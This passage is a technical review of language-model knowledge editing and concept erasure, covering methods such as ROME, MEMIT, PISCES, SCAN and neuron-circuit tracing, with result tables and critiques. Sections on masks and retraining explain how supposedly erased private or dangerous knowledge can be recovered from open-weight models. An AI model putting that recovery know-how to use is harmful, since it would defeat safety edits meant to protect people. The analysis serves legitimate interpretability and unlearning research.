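ROME was designed to make one edit at a time, and after 3,000 edits the model was close to useless. AlphaEdit did much better, but it still changed most unrelated predictions and reduced general ability by more than half. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's success rate on the same facts was zero.

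KLOD, Jeong and colleagues' own method, fine-tunes the second MLP matrix of one layer. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the new answer's probability towards 1 and doesn't control the probabilities of other words. KLOD stops at 0.85 and tries to keep the other words in proportion, so a word that was twice as probable as another before the edit should still be twice as probable afterwards. KLOD hardly reduced general ability, but it still changed more than half of the unrelated predictions on CounterFact. On ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, it preserved 86 per cent of unrelated predictions.

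The comparison probably favours KLOD. Its developers ran the tests, and it trained on all 3,000 edits together in several passes, while the methods that support batches received 100 edits at a time. Someone who corrects a model every week could not train on all the edits together, because the later ones are not yet known. The edit success and generality figures may also be too high for all methods, because the test gives the model the correct beginning of an answer when it predicts the rest. Even so, the results suggest that in 2026 models can take thousands of edits without losing much general ability, but that preserving unrelated answers is still unsolved.

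### Edits that hide the old answer

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that the old answer is often still available after an edit like ROME's, although people usually describe such edits as replacing one fact with another. To find weights that many different edits depend on, they trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits, each made in its own copy of the model. The mask marks each weight in the matrix that ROME changed as one to keep or set to zero. Training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, set few weights to zero, and left the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model.

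They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training. The table shows how often the original answer again became more probable than the new one, and how often the model's top prediction was the same as before the edit.

| Method and model | Weights set to zero | Original answer preferred | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
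| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7 per cent of cases, and usually in fewer than 2. Almost all the subjects were new to the mask, so it could not simply have memorised the original answers. It also repaired some of the damage from ROME. In GPT-2 XL, an edit raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. But the new facts used the same ten relations as the training facts, so it is unclear how well a mask would work on other kinds of facts.

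To find out how the edits work, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer added to the score of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP block contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally contributed to the original one. Later attention layers then amplified this signal, while later MLP blocks behaved much as before. The edited model gave its new answers an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers in the unedited model. With the mask in place, the extra contribution from attention largely disappeared. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact rather than overwrite it.

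An example from Benz and colleagues is consistent with this. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, words connected with South Africa first appeared among the leading candidates for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 39 of 48. After an edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. The model seemed to retrieve the new fact differently from the old one.

The way ROME works should lead to some suppression. Its formula completely replaces the output of one MLP block at the subject's last token but does not change any other layer. If several layers contribute to a fact, the other contributions remain and the new signal has to outweigh them. The mask may also recover some of the fact from the edited matrix, because ROME adds a term to the original weights without removing them.

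The claim that all such edits need the same mechanism is harder to establish. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing the model, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They take this as proof that the mechanism is necessary, but those 38 per cent of edits succeeded without the masked weights. They also tested only ROME and MEMIT, so AlphaEdit and fine-tuning might work differently.

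An old answer that remains in the model may not matter to someone correcting outdated information, provided it stays hidden. Holmov and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues (2025) in which edited models returned to their original answers when users worded prompts to make them do so. It is more serious for the old information to remain if the edit is meant to remove private or dangerous information from a model whose weights are public. Anyone could then try to recover it with a mask, and the usual tests of edit success, generality and locality would not reveal the risk, because they only measure what the edited model outputs before anyone tampers with it.

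## Edits guided by learned features and by known mechanisms

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change a layer's weights without using any description of what its neurons do. Other methods use more knowledge of the model to try to make edits more precise. One breaks each neuron's output vector into learned features and edits only those linked to the target concept. Another changes only the layers that carry out one step in recalling a fact, without splitting their neurons into features.

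### Removing one feature from an output vector

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, present a method called PISCES, which aims to remove everything a model knows about a concept such as golf or Harry Potter. It starts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of an MLP block. Those outputs are sums of the neurons' output vectors, so both lie in the same space, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the SAE directly to the vectors. It rewrites each one as a combination of features:

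dᵢ ≈ m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature and m₁ is the amount of it in the output vector. The SAE was trained only on sums of many output vectors, so it may describe single ones less accurately.

The next step is to find the concept's features. For "Culture of Greece", Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the most distinctive words from the Wikipedia article, picked "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" by hand, and added similar tokens such as "Athenian" and the German "Griechenland". They used vocabulary projection to list the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses most, and kept features with more than four tokens from the Greek list. A person checked the remaining candidates, which usually took less than a minute, and kept a feature that promoted only variants of "Greek" and "Greece" but rejected one that promoted "Greece" along with "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians".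 Finally, they dropped any feature whose removal clearly lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. The selection depends on how features affect the model's output, so it doesn't need a label for the inputs that activate a neuron.

PISCES edits only neurons whose output vectors contain a lot of a chosen feature, compared with the neuron that has the most. In those vectors it replaces the amount m with a negative number,

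m′ = −μ · m_max

where m_max is the largest amount in any neuron and μ sets the strength of the edit. If a neuron usually has a negative activation on texts about the concept, the sign has to be the other way round, because the neuron would otherwise promote the concept.

A small example shows how this differs from deleting the neuron. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0), feature B has the direction (0, 1), and a neuron's output vector is (3, 4), so it contains 3 of A and 4 of B. Suppose also that no other neuron contains more of A. With μ = 4, the smallest value that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried, the new amount of A is −4 × 3 = −12.

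| Edit | Output vector | Amount of A | Amount of B | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Delete the neuron | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Set A to zero | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| PISCES with μ = 4 | (−12, 4) | −12 | 4 | 15 |

PISCES leaves B unchanged but changes the output vector three times as much as deletion does. The neuron still fires on the same texts, so on a text about B it now pushes the model away from A. This does no harm as long as predicting the text doesn't require A.

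The edit is riskier if the features overlap. If the two directions have a dot product of 0.4, the original vector's component along B is 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.2. The edit changes it to 4 − 0.4 × 12 = −0.8, so the neuron then works against B. Related concepts probably overlap more than unrelated ones, so the edit would be most likely to damage those.

### What PISCES removes and what comes back

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-it. They removed eleven concepts, one at a time, including baseball, Ancient Rome, guns and uranium. After each removal, they asked the edited model 50 simple questions about the concept and further questions about related topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the concept was Harry Potter. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

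To test whether the edit had removed the knowledge, they trained the edited model on texts about the concept, after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. If the model's answers improved anyway, the knowledge was probably still there.

They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two methods based on further training, RMU and ELM. RMU trains the model to change its internal states on texts about the concept, and ELM trains a small add-on to the weights. Each method had 100 settings to choose from. The table gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's score. A good method has low numbers in the first and last columns of results and high numbers in the other two.

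| Model | Method | Target concept | Related topics | MMLU | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
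| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally before retraining. After it, the RMU model recovered almost all of the lost knowledge, and the PISCES model recovered about two thirds. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining as well as PISCES did, but it had also halved the model's score for following ordinary instructions. The MEMIT model may therefore have been so badly damaged that it was slow to learn anything.

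"Erasure" is still too strong a word for what PISCES does, because retraining can restore much of the lost accuracy even when an edit succeeds on direct questions. Retraining Llama on texts that should not have contained the answers raised its accuracy from 7.7 to 65.4 per cent of the original. After the removal of golf, Gemma kept only 4 per cent of its accuracy on the subject and often gave fluent wrong answers. When asked which part of a golf course contains the cup, it gave an answer about the pocket of a pool table. Retraining then brought back 77 per cent of the original accuracy.

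The edits were less effective for uranium and pornography, where the selected features did not match the target concept. The uranium features, for example, represented nuclear matters in general. Gemma kept 37 and 40 per cent of its accuracy on these two concepts, compared with 3 to 27 per cent on the other nine.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that MMLU scores fell as the number of selected features rose, with a correlation of −0.64, and suggest that small errors from many edited vectors add up. The correlation depends almost entirely on one concept, guns, which had the most features (17) and the lowest MMLU score (85 per cent). Across the other ten concepts, it is about −0.17. Removing the concept of guns from the model also reduced its accuracy on related topics by more than a third.

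PISCES clearly did well against other methods of removing a concept, but the experiment can't show how much of its success comes from splitting neurons into features. This is because no baseline deletes the neurons it edits entirely, or removes the part of each vector that points towards the concept's words without using an SAE.

### Editing the layers that look up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) worked with much larger units, whole MLP layers, and asked which to edit. They relied on an earlier account of how models recall an athlete's sport. It has the same two steps as the account Meng and colleagues proposed: MLP blocks, in this case in early layers, look up the sport at the tokens of the athlete's name, and later components, including attention heads, extract it.

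An edit could change either the lookup or the extraction. Suppose an editor wants the model to say that a basketball player plays golf, and changes only the extraction. The model might then complete "He plays the sport of" with "golf", while "basketball" is still present in the running state. It could still answer "basketball" to a multiple-choice question, because it would use the information in the running state to choose a letter. If the editor changes the lookup instead, "basketball" never enters the running state, whatever the form of the question.

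To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the running state after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the MLP blocks in those layers. The facts in CounterFact have too many different answers for such classifiers, so the researchers first identified the components that directly affect the answer, and then the MLP blocks that influence the answer most through those components.

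They compared the lookup layers with components chosen by causal tracing or by attribution patching, a faster approximation. Both methods measure only how a component affects the final output. They also compared the lookup layers with random components, all MLP blocks, and the whole model. In each case they fine-tuned only the chosen weights, with a training objective that also rewarded keeping other facts and ordinary language ability.

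One task was to make the model forget the sport of every basketball player in a set of 1,567 athletes from three sports. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the edit.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
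| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After an edit at the components found by attribution patching, the model never gave the right answer to the original prompt but still chose it in 77 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers almost removed this gap, but so did training the whole model. A score of 11 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four sports, which suggests that the model had learned to avoid "basketball". Avoiding it would not have caused errors on the other athletes, because none of them played basketball.

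A second task ruled out this shortcut. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes, assigned each a wrong sport, and required the model to keep the right sport for everyone else. On the multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer more often than edits anywhere else, with a lead of more than 40 per cent. These edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about facts from CounterFact, and nearly always did best on rephrased prompts. When Guo and colleagues instead taught the model that every player of one sport plays golf, the choice of layers made little difference.

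They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the components found by causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20 per cent for those edited at the lookup layers. But editing random components, random MLP blocks or the whole model was competitive with editing the lookup layers on this test, so the result is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for choosing the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7 per cent, so the test could barely distinguish the methods.

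These findings fit Hase and colleagues' conclusion that causal tracing does not predict how well an edit works. Guo and colleagues also found tracing to be a poor guide, with the edits it guided often working no better than training the whole model. When they tested with the prompt format used in training, nearly all the locations worked about equally well, much as ROME could insert a fact at almost any layer. The differences appeared when they changed the form of the question, which Hase and colleagues' rewrite score does not test. Edits in many places can change the answer to a given prompt, but an edit probably has to act before the model finishes looking up the old fact to keep that fact from affecting other prompts.

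The classifier results support this explanation. After edits based on causal tracing or attribution patching, the original sport could still be identified from the early layers almost perfectly. After edits to the lookup layers, the classifiers usually detected the original sport less often and the new one more often, although training all MLP blocks or the whole model worked about as well in Gemma-2-9B.

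Knowing roughly when the model retrieves a fact helped Guo and colleagues choose among very large components, without any labels for the neurons inside them. In one CounterFact experiment, the lookup layers held about 1.1 billion weights. The case for using a known mechanism is therefore quite different from the case for using finer units.

### SCAN and long series of edits

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines learned features with a circuit for each fact. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has a reading vector and an output vector, but training allows only a few features to be active at once.

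To find the circuit for an old answer, SCAN estimates how strongly each active feature influences each later feature and the answer. The direct influence of feature u on feature v is approximately

activation of u × rate at which v changes with u

Influence can also pass through other features. If u has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer, and an influence of 0.5 on another feature that in turn has an influence of 0.4 on the answer, the total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. With all the direct influences in a matrix A, the total over paths of every length is

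A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. SCAN keeps the most influential connections and drops the rest.

Many of the remaining features are too general to edit. When Liu and colleagues asked for the mother tongues of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart, two features were active for both. One promoted "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic", and the other promoted "Korean", "Japanese" and "Indonesian". Both features belong to the circuit for each answer, but editing either would affect answers about other people's languages. SCAN therefore uses only features that are active at the last token of the subject's name.

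It then adjusts the output vectors of these features until the model gives the new answer, and adds the difference to the model's running state. This is steering and not a weight edit. SCAN stores the adjusted vectors separately and has to decide for each new prompt whether to use them. It finds the prompt's circuit and compares the selected features with those stored for each edit:

overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

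Liu and colleagues tested how well the features can be used to tell prompts apart, with an overlap threshold of 0.25. Two sets of ten features have that overlap if they share four, because the two sets then contain 16 distinct features and 4/16 = 0.25. In Qwen3-8B, the features at the subject's last token overlapped by 0.59 on average between a prompt and its rephrasing, and by 0.16 between a prompt and an unrelated one. With all the features in the circuit, the averages were 0.26 and 0.30, so unrelated prompts overlapped slightly more than rephrasings did.

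Liu and colleagues made 1,000 sequential edits to each of three models, using three sets of facts. The table shows the CounterFact results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages. Reliability is their term for edit success.

| Method | Changes the model's weights | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 37.2 | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| MEMIT | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
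| AlphaEdit | Yes | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| GRACE | No | 100.0 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
| MELO | No | 90.1 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| SCAN | No | 100.0 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

SCAN also had the best balance of the three measures in the other two models and on the other two sets of facts, with generality of at least 87 per cent and locality of at least 89 per cent. The models' scores on six tests of general ability, including MMLU and school mathematics, stayed roughly constant for up to 3,000 edits with SCAN. With MEMIT and RECT, another method that changes weights, the scores fell almost to zero after 2,000 edits.

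The comparison with methods that change the weights is somewhat uneven, because SCAN's model is identical to the original whenever no stored edit matches the prompt. Its good results on general tests therefore mainly show that edits rarely start by mistake. GRACE and MELO are fairer comparisons, because they also store edits separately and apply them only when a prompt seems to match. GRACE hardly ever applied an edit to a rephrased prompt, while SCAN usually did, so SCAN's main advantage over GRACE may be a better test for when to apply an edit.

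That test may have a weakness, because a language model processes each token without seeing the later ones. If two questions start with the same name, the features active at the name are the same, whether the question is about the person's language or employer. SCAN can distinguish the questions only by which of these features influence the answer. CounterFact's usual locality prompts ask about other subjects, so they would not reveal an edit that wrongly affects other facts about the same person. SCAN also has to trace a circuit for each new prompt, which adds to the computation needed to run the model.

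### How flaws in the features affect an edit

An SAE rarely reproduces its input exactly. It leaves a reconstruction error e, so an output vector is really

dᵢ = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + e

PISCES replaces the vector with the sum of its edited features, which discards e, the part of the vector that the features don't capture. Suppose an output vector is (3, 4, 1) and the SAE has features only for the first two coordinates. Setting the first feature to zero and rebuilding the vector gives (0, 4, 0). The edit also removes the third coordinate, which may have nothing to do with the target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit this damage by editing only the neurons that contain the most of a chosen feature.

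An editor could also keep the error and change only the chosen feature:

dᵢ′ = dᵢ + (m′ − m)w

In the example, this gives (0, 4, 1). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use the same correction in *Steering LLMs?* when they steer a model with SAE features. But if the SAE has no feature for part of the target concept, that part is in e and remains after the edit. Discarding e would avoid this but risks side effects.

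A concept can also be spread over several features. In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for guns might split into features for rifles, pistols and gun laws. An editor who wants to remove the whole concept then has to find all of these features and change more of the model. PISCES selected 17 features for guns and only four for Ancient Rome, though guns may just be a broader subject.

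Feature absorption is harder to notice. Training an SAE penalises the use of many features at once. Every text about rifles is also about guns, so the SAE can use one fewer feature on these texts by including the gun direction in "rifle" and leaving "gun" inactive. The gun feature will still look right in its strongest examples, but its label has low precision. Removing "gun" would leave behind the part of the concept that "rifle" has absorbed, and removing "rifle" would also remove some general knowledge about guns.

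There is also no single correct set of features. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that an SAE's features may not be a complete list, and cite work by Paulo and Belrose (2026) in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. Two people editing the same model with the same target could therefore make different edits because they used different SAEs.

### Labels for features and simpler alternatives

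Features need labels too, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful these labels are. It used 500 automatically written labels for SAE features from each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. An OpenAI model wrote texts that fitted each label and texts that did not. Wu and colleagues then tested whether different methods could detect the concept in a text and steer the Gemma model to write about it.

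Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods, averages the model's internal states separately over texts with the concept and texts without it, then subtracts one average from the other. The resulting direction can be used both to detect the concept and to steer the model. Wu and colleagues used 144 example texts per concept.

The table shows averages over the four places. The detection score is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. A zero on any rating makes the combined score zero.

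| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model towards it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

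The SAE features did poorly even though the concepts came from their own labels. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, which suggests that many labels were attached to the wrong feature or described the right one badly. However, a detector that only counted words did about as well, so the texts must have contained some easy clues.

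The better detectors did not improve steering at all. So a feature, like a neuron, can be a good sign that a concept is present but have little influence on what the model does. PISCES avoids part of this problem by choosing features based on the words they promote.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench's labels made it unfair to SAEs. They matched features of the larger Gemma model with tags users had given posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. A feature got a label if it was active on many of the tagged posts and few of the others. They filtered out features with little effect on the model's output and kept only the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in AxBench, though usually less well than prompting.

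Part of the gain probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also did better with the new labels. But the gap between features and prompting in how well they introduced the concept had nearly closed, so the labels must have improved too. The filter for effects on the output contributed only modestly. The study shows that an SAE contains some features with accurate labels and real effects, but it is weak evidence about a typical feature because it discards all but the best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "*controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for research than in production.

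Steering results don't carry over directly to weight edits. Adding a concept to a model's answers is a different task from removing one, and a weak means of adding it might still be adequate for removing it. But AxBench does raise the question of whether an editor needs an SAE. With enough labelled texts, one could compute a difference-in-means direction u of length 1 and remove it from an output vector directly:

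dᵢ′ = dᵢ − (dᵢ·u)u

This edit has no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on whether an SAE learned the right feature. But the editor must know the concept in advance and collect good examples, and the direction could include other things the examples have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest supervised methods as a possible replacement for the SAE in PISCES but leave the comparison to future work.

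## A neuron circuit for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B

SAE features have flaws of their own, and researchers have to train a separate SAE for each place in the model they want to study. Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) make the strongest case so far for doing without SAEs. They traced circuits of ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found them about as small as circuits of SAE features. They also found a single neuron that could switch the model's answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most of 50 test questions.

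### How to score a circuit

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four types of sentence, each with 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. In each pair, one sentence has a singular subject and the other a plural one.

Let m be the model's raw score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. Two measures then show how good a circuit is:

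Faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

"Circuit only" means the experimenters ablate every unit outside the circuit, and "nothing" means they ablate every unit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Despite the name, its completeness is 0, because the behaviour should disappear when the circuit is ablated.

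Suppose the right verb leads by 6 in the whole model and by 1 with everything ablated. If it leads by 5.5 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.9. If it leads by 1.5 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is (1.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.1.

Completeness matters more than faithfulness to an editor who wants to remove a behaviour. A model might contain two groups of neurons that can each produce the right verb alone. Either group would then have a faithfulness of 1, but deleting it would not change the model's choice of verb, so its completeness would also be 1.

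### Two changes that closed the gap with SAE features

Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring them after the MLP block's second weight matrix. Measuring them before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama, and Arora and colleagues found a similar difference in two Gemma 2 models. Attribution scores, which estimate how much each unit affects the model's output, also varied more among neurons than among the MLP's output coordinates, so a circuit of neurons could reach the same total effect with fewer units.

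This still left neurons somewhat behind SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better way of choosing which neurons to include.

The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to change its activation and run the model again, but doing this for every neuron at every token would take millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. The gradient is accurate only for very small changes. Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, averages the gradient over several steps, but takes longer and can still be noisy in deep models.

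RelP, short for relevance patching, corrects the rate instead. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested it on large components such as whole MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues developed the method at about the same time and applied it to single neurons. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences in a pair and record every neuron's activation.
2. For the original sentence, hold three things fixed at their actual values. These are the attention weights, the factor by which the model rescales its running state before each block, and the multiplier inside SiLU (SiLU multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z).
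3. Work backwards from the output to find how much m changes per unit of each neuron's activation in this simplified model. Wherever a gated MLP block multiplies two readings together, halve the result. Call the final rate ρ.
4. Multiply ρ by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences:

score = (activation on the original − activation on its partner) × ρ

SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at z = −1.28. The curve is flat there, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of this value to z. Holding the multiplier fixed at 0.22 attributes all of it to z, because −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28.

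The halving prevents double counting. If a block's two readings are 2x and 3x, their product at x = 1 is 6, but its rate of change there is 12. Multiplying that rate by x would credit x with 12, twice the actual output.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared such estimates with the effects of swapping activations, on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave an object to whom. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching's estimates and 0.956 for RelP's. But on a benchmark of circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that RelP had the same average error as the best method using ordinary gradients.

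With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues measured both on the original model, so errors in RelP's approximation could make a circuit larger than necessary but could not inflate its scores. They counted each neuron separately at each token, which gives about 2.3 million units for a five-token sentence. The circuit contains a tiny fraction of these units, although the test sentences all follow simple templates.

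The connections between the neurons were less sparse. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections among them to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used learned features to find these steps in one of Anthropic's Claude models. Arora and colleagues later looked for them among the neurons of Llama's chat version.

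They traced the five next tokens with the highest scores back through the model, and kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the total. This left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels, using the labels of Choi and colleagues, and sorted them into six groups:

- "capital" (six neurons)
- "state" (six)
- "Dallas" (two)
- "Texas" (two)
- "say a capital" (four)
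- "say Austin" (three)

The neurons' labels match the names of their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron has a label about words ending in "un".

Arora and colleagues then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. This supports the idea that the model identifies the state before it produces the capital.

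Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 had the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. Its negative activations are labelled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". In a test on all 50 questions of this kind, multiplying this one neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 could flip the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL with such a predictable effect, but their test, which swapped activations, was harder.

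The neuron's label fits its role only roughly. The only "is" in the question comes before the word "capital", so at that point the model has no information yet that the question is about capitals. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the activation that matters probably occurs near there, on a token the label doesn't cover.

### How much the labels contributed

Arora and colleagues found these neurons by attribution and read the labels afterwards, so the Dallas experiment does not show that an editor could have found them by searching for labels about capitals. They selected 23 neurons and left out the other 234, more than nine tenths of the traced circuit. They also knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, so it is less surprising that their own groups match.

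Before choosing the 23 neurons, Arora and colleagues removed 12 others that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Because these 12 are not specific to any one task, leaving them out makes a circuit easier to understand, but they may still affect the output a great deal. In an experiment on how the model guesses a user's gender, several of them had average attribution scores around 10 per cent of the total. Arora and colleagues tested the Dallas groups by steering, but did not report faithfulness or completeness scores for the 23 neurons.

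The steering results also lack a comparison with random groups of neurons from the same circuit. Tracing had already selected all 257 neurons for their influence on the answer, and the range of steering values, from −4 to 4, is wide enough that one could easily change it. The direction of the changes is better evidence for the groups' roles than the fact that the answer changed.

Other experiments in the paper show how much a search by label could miss. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems and found, for each digit, at least one neuron that influenced the answer only when the sum ended in that digit. They measured how well each neuron separated those sums from the rest with an AUC, which here is the probability that the neuron has a higher attribution score on a sum ending in its digit than on another sum.

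| Last digit of the sum | AUC | Part of the neuron's automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | The conjunction "and" before lists |
| 5 | 0.995 | Responding to numerical information |
| 7 | 0.990 | Years such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about US presidents or history |

The label for 7 contains a clue, since both years end in 7, but someone looking for neurons involved in addition would probably have skipped it. Arora and colleagues also read the top-activating texts for neuron 4,140 in layer 17 in the grammar task and found that it responds to plural nouns in several languages, although its automatic label describes words for "qualities or categories". The labels often described something other than the clear roles the neurons had in these tasks.

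### From steering a neuron to editing its weights

Arora and colleagues did not change any weights, but it is easy to turn their single-neuron experiment into an edit. A neuron adds aᵢ(x)·dᵢ to the running state, and steering by α changes this to

(α·aᵢ(x))·dᵢ = aᵢ(x)·(α·dᵢ)

The right-hand side is what the neuron would add if an editor multiplied its output vector by α. Scaling the output vector therefore has exactly the same effect in a single run of the model as steering the neuron at every token. For neuron 8,079, the edit would change 4,096 of the model's 8 billion weights.

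Steering a group of neurons is only approximately equivalent to scaling their output vectors when the neurons are in different layers. Suppose an early neuron has an activation of 2 and a later one has an activation of 3, of which 1 comes from the early neuron. Steering both by one half sets their activations to 1 and 1.5. Halving both output vectors instead also halves the early neuron's contribution to the later one, whose activation falls from 3 to 2.5. With its output vector halved, the later neuron then contributes as much as an activation of 1.25 did before the edit.

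A bigger difference is that the edit would apply to all text, including text where the neuron's activation is positive, which the label for negative activations does not cover. Arora and colleagues report no tests of the steered model outside the task, so the result is not evidence about locality.

Even within this task, editing the neuron would be a poor way to correct a single fact. Its effect recurs across many states, which makes it useful as evidence but also means that an edit intended to change the answer about Dallas would probably change the answers about other cities too. The neuron would be a better target for changing how the model chooses between a state and its capital in general.

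### Grouping and labelling neurons automatically

Sorting neurons by hand is slow and depends on the judgement of the person doing it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automates the work. For each neuron in a circuit, ADAG records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects and uses language models to describe each group.

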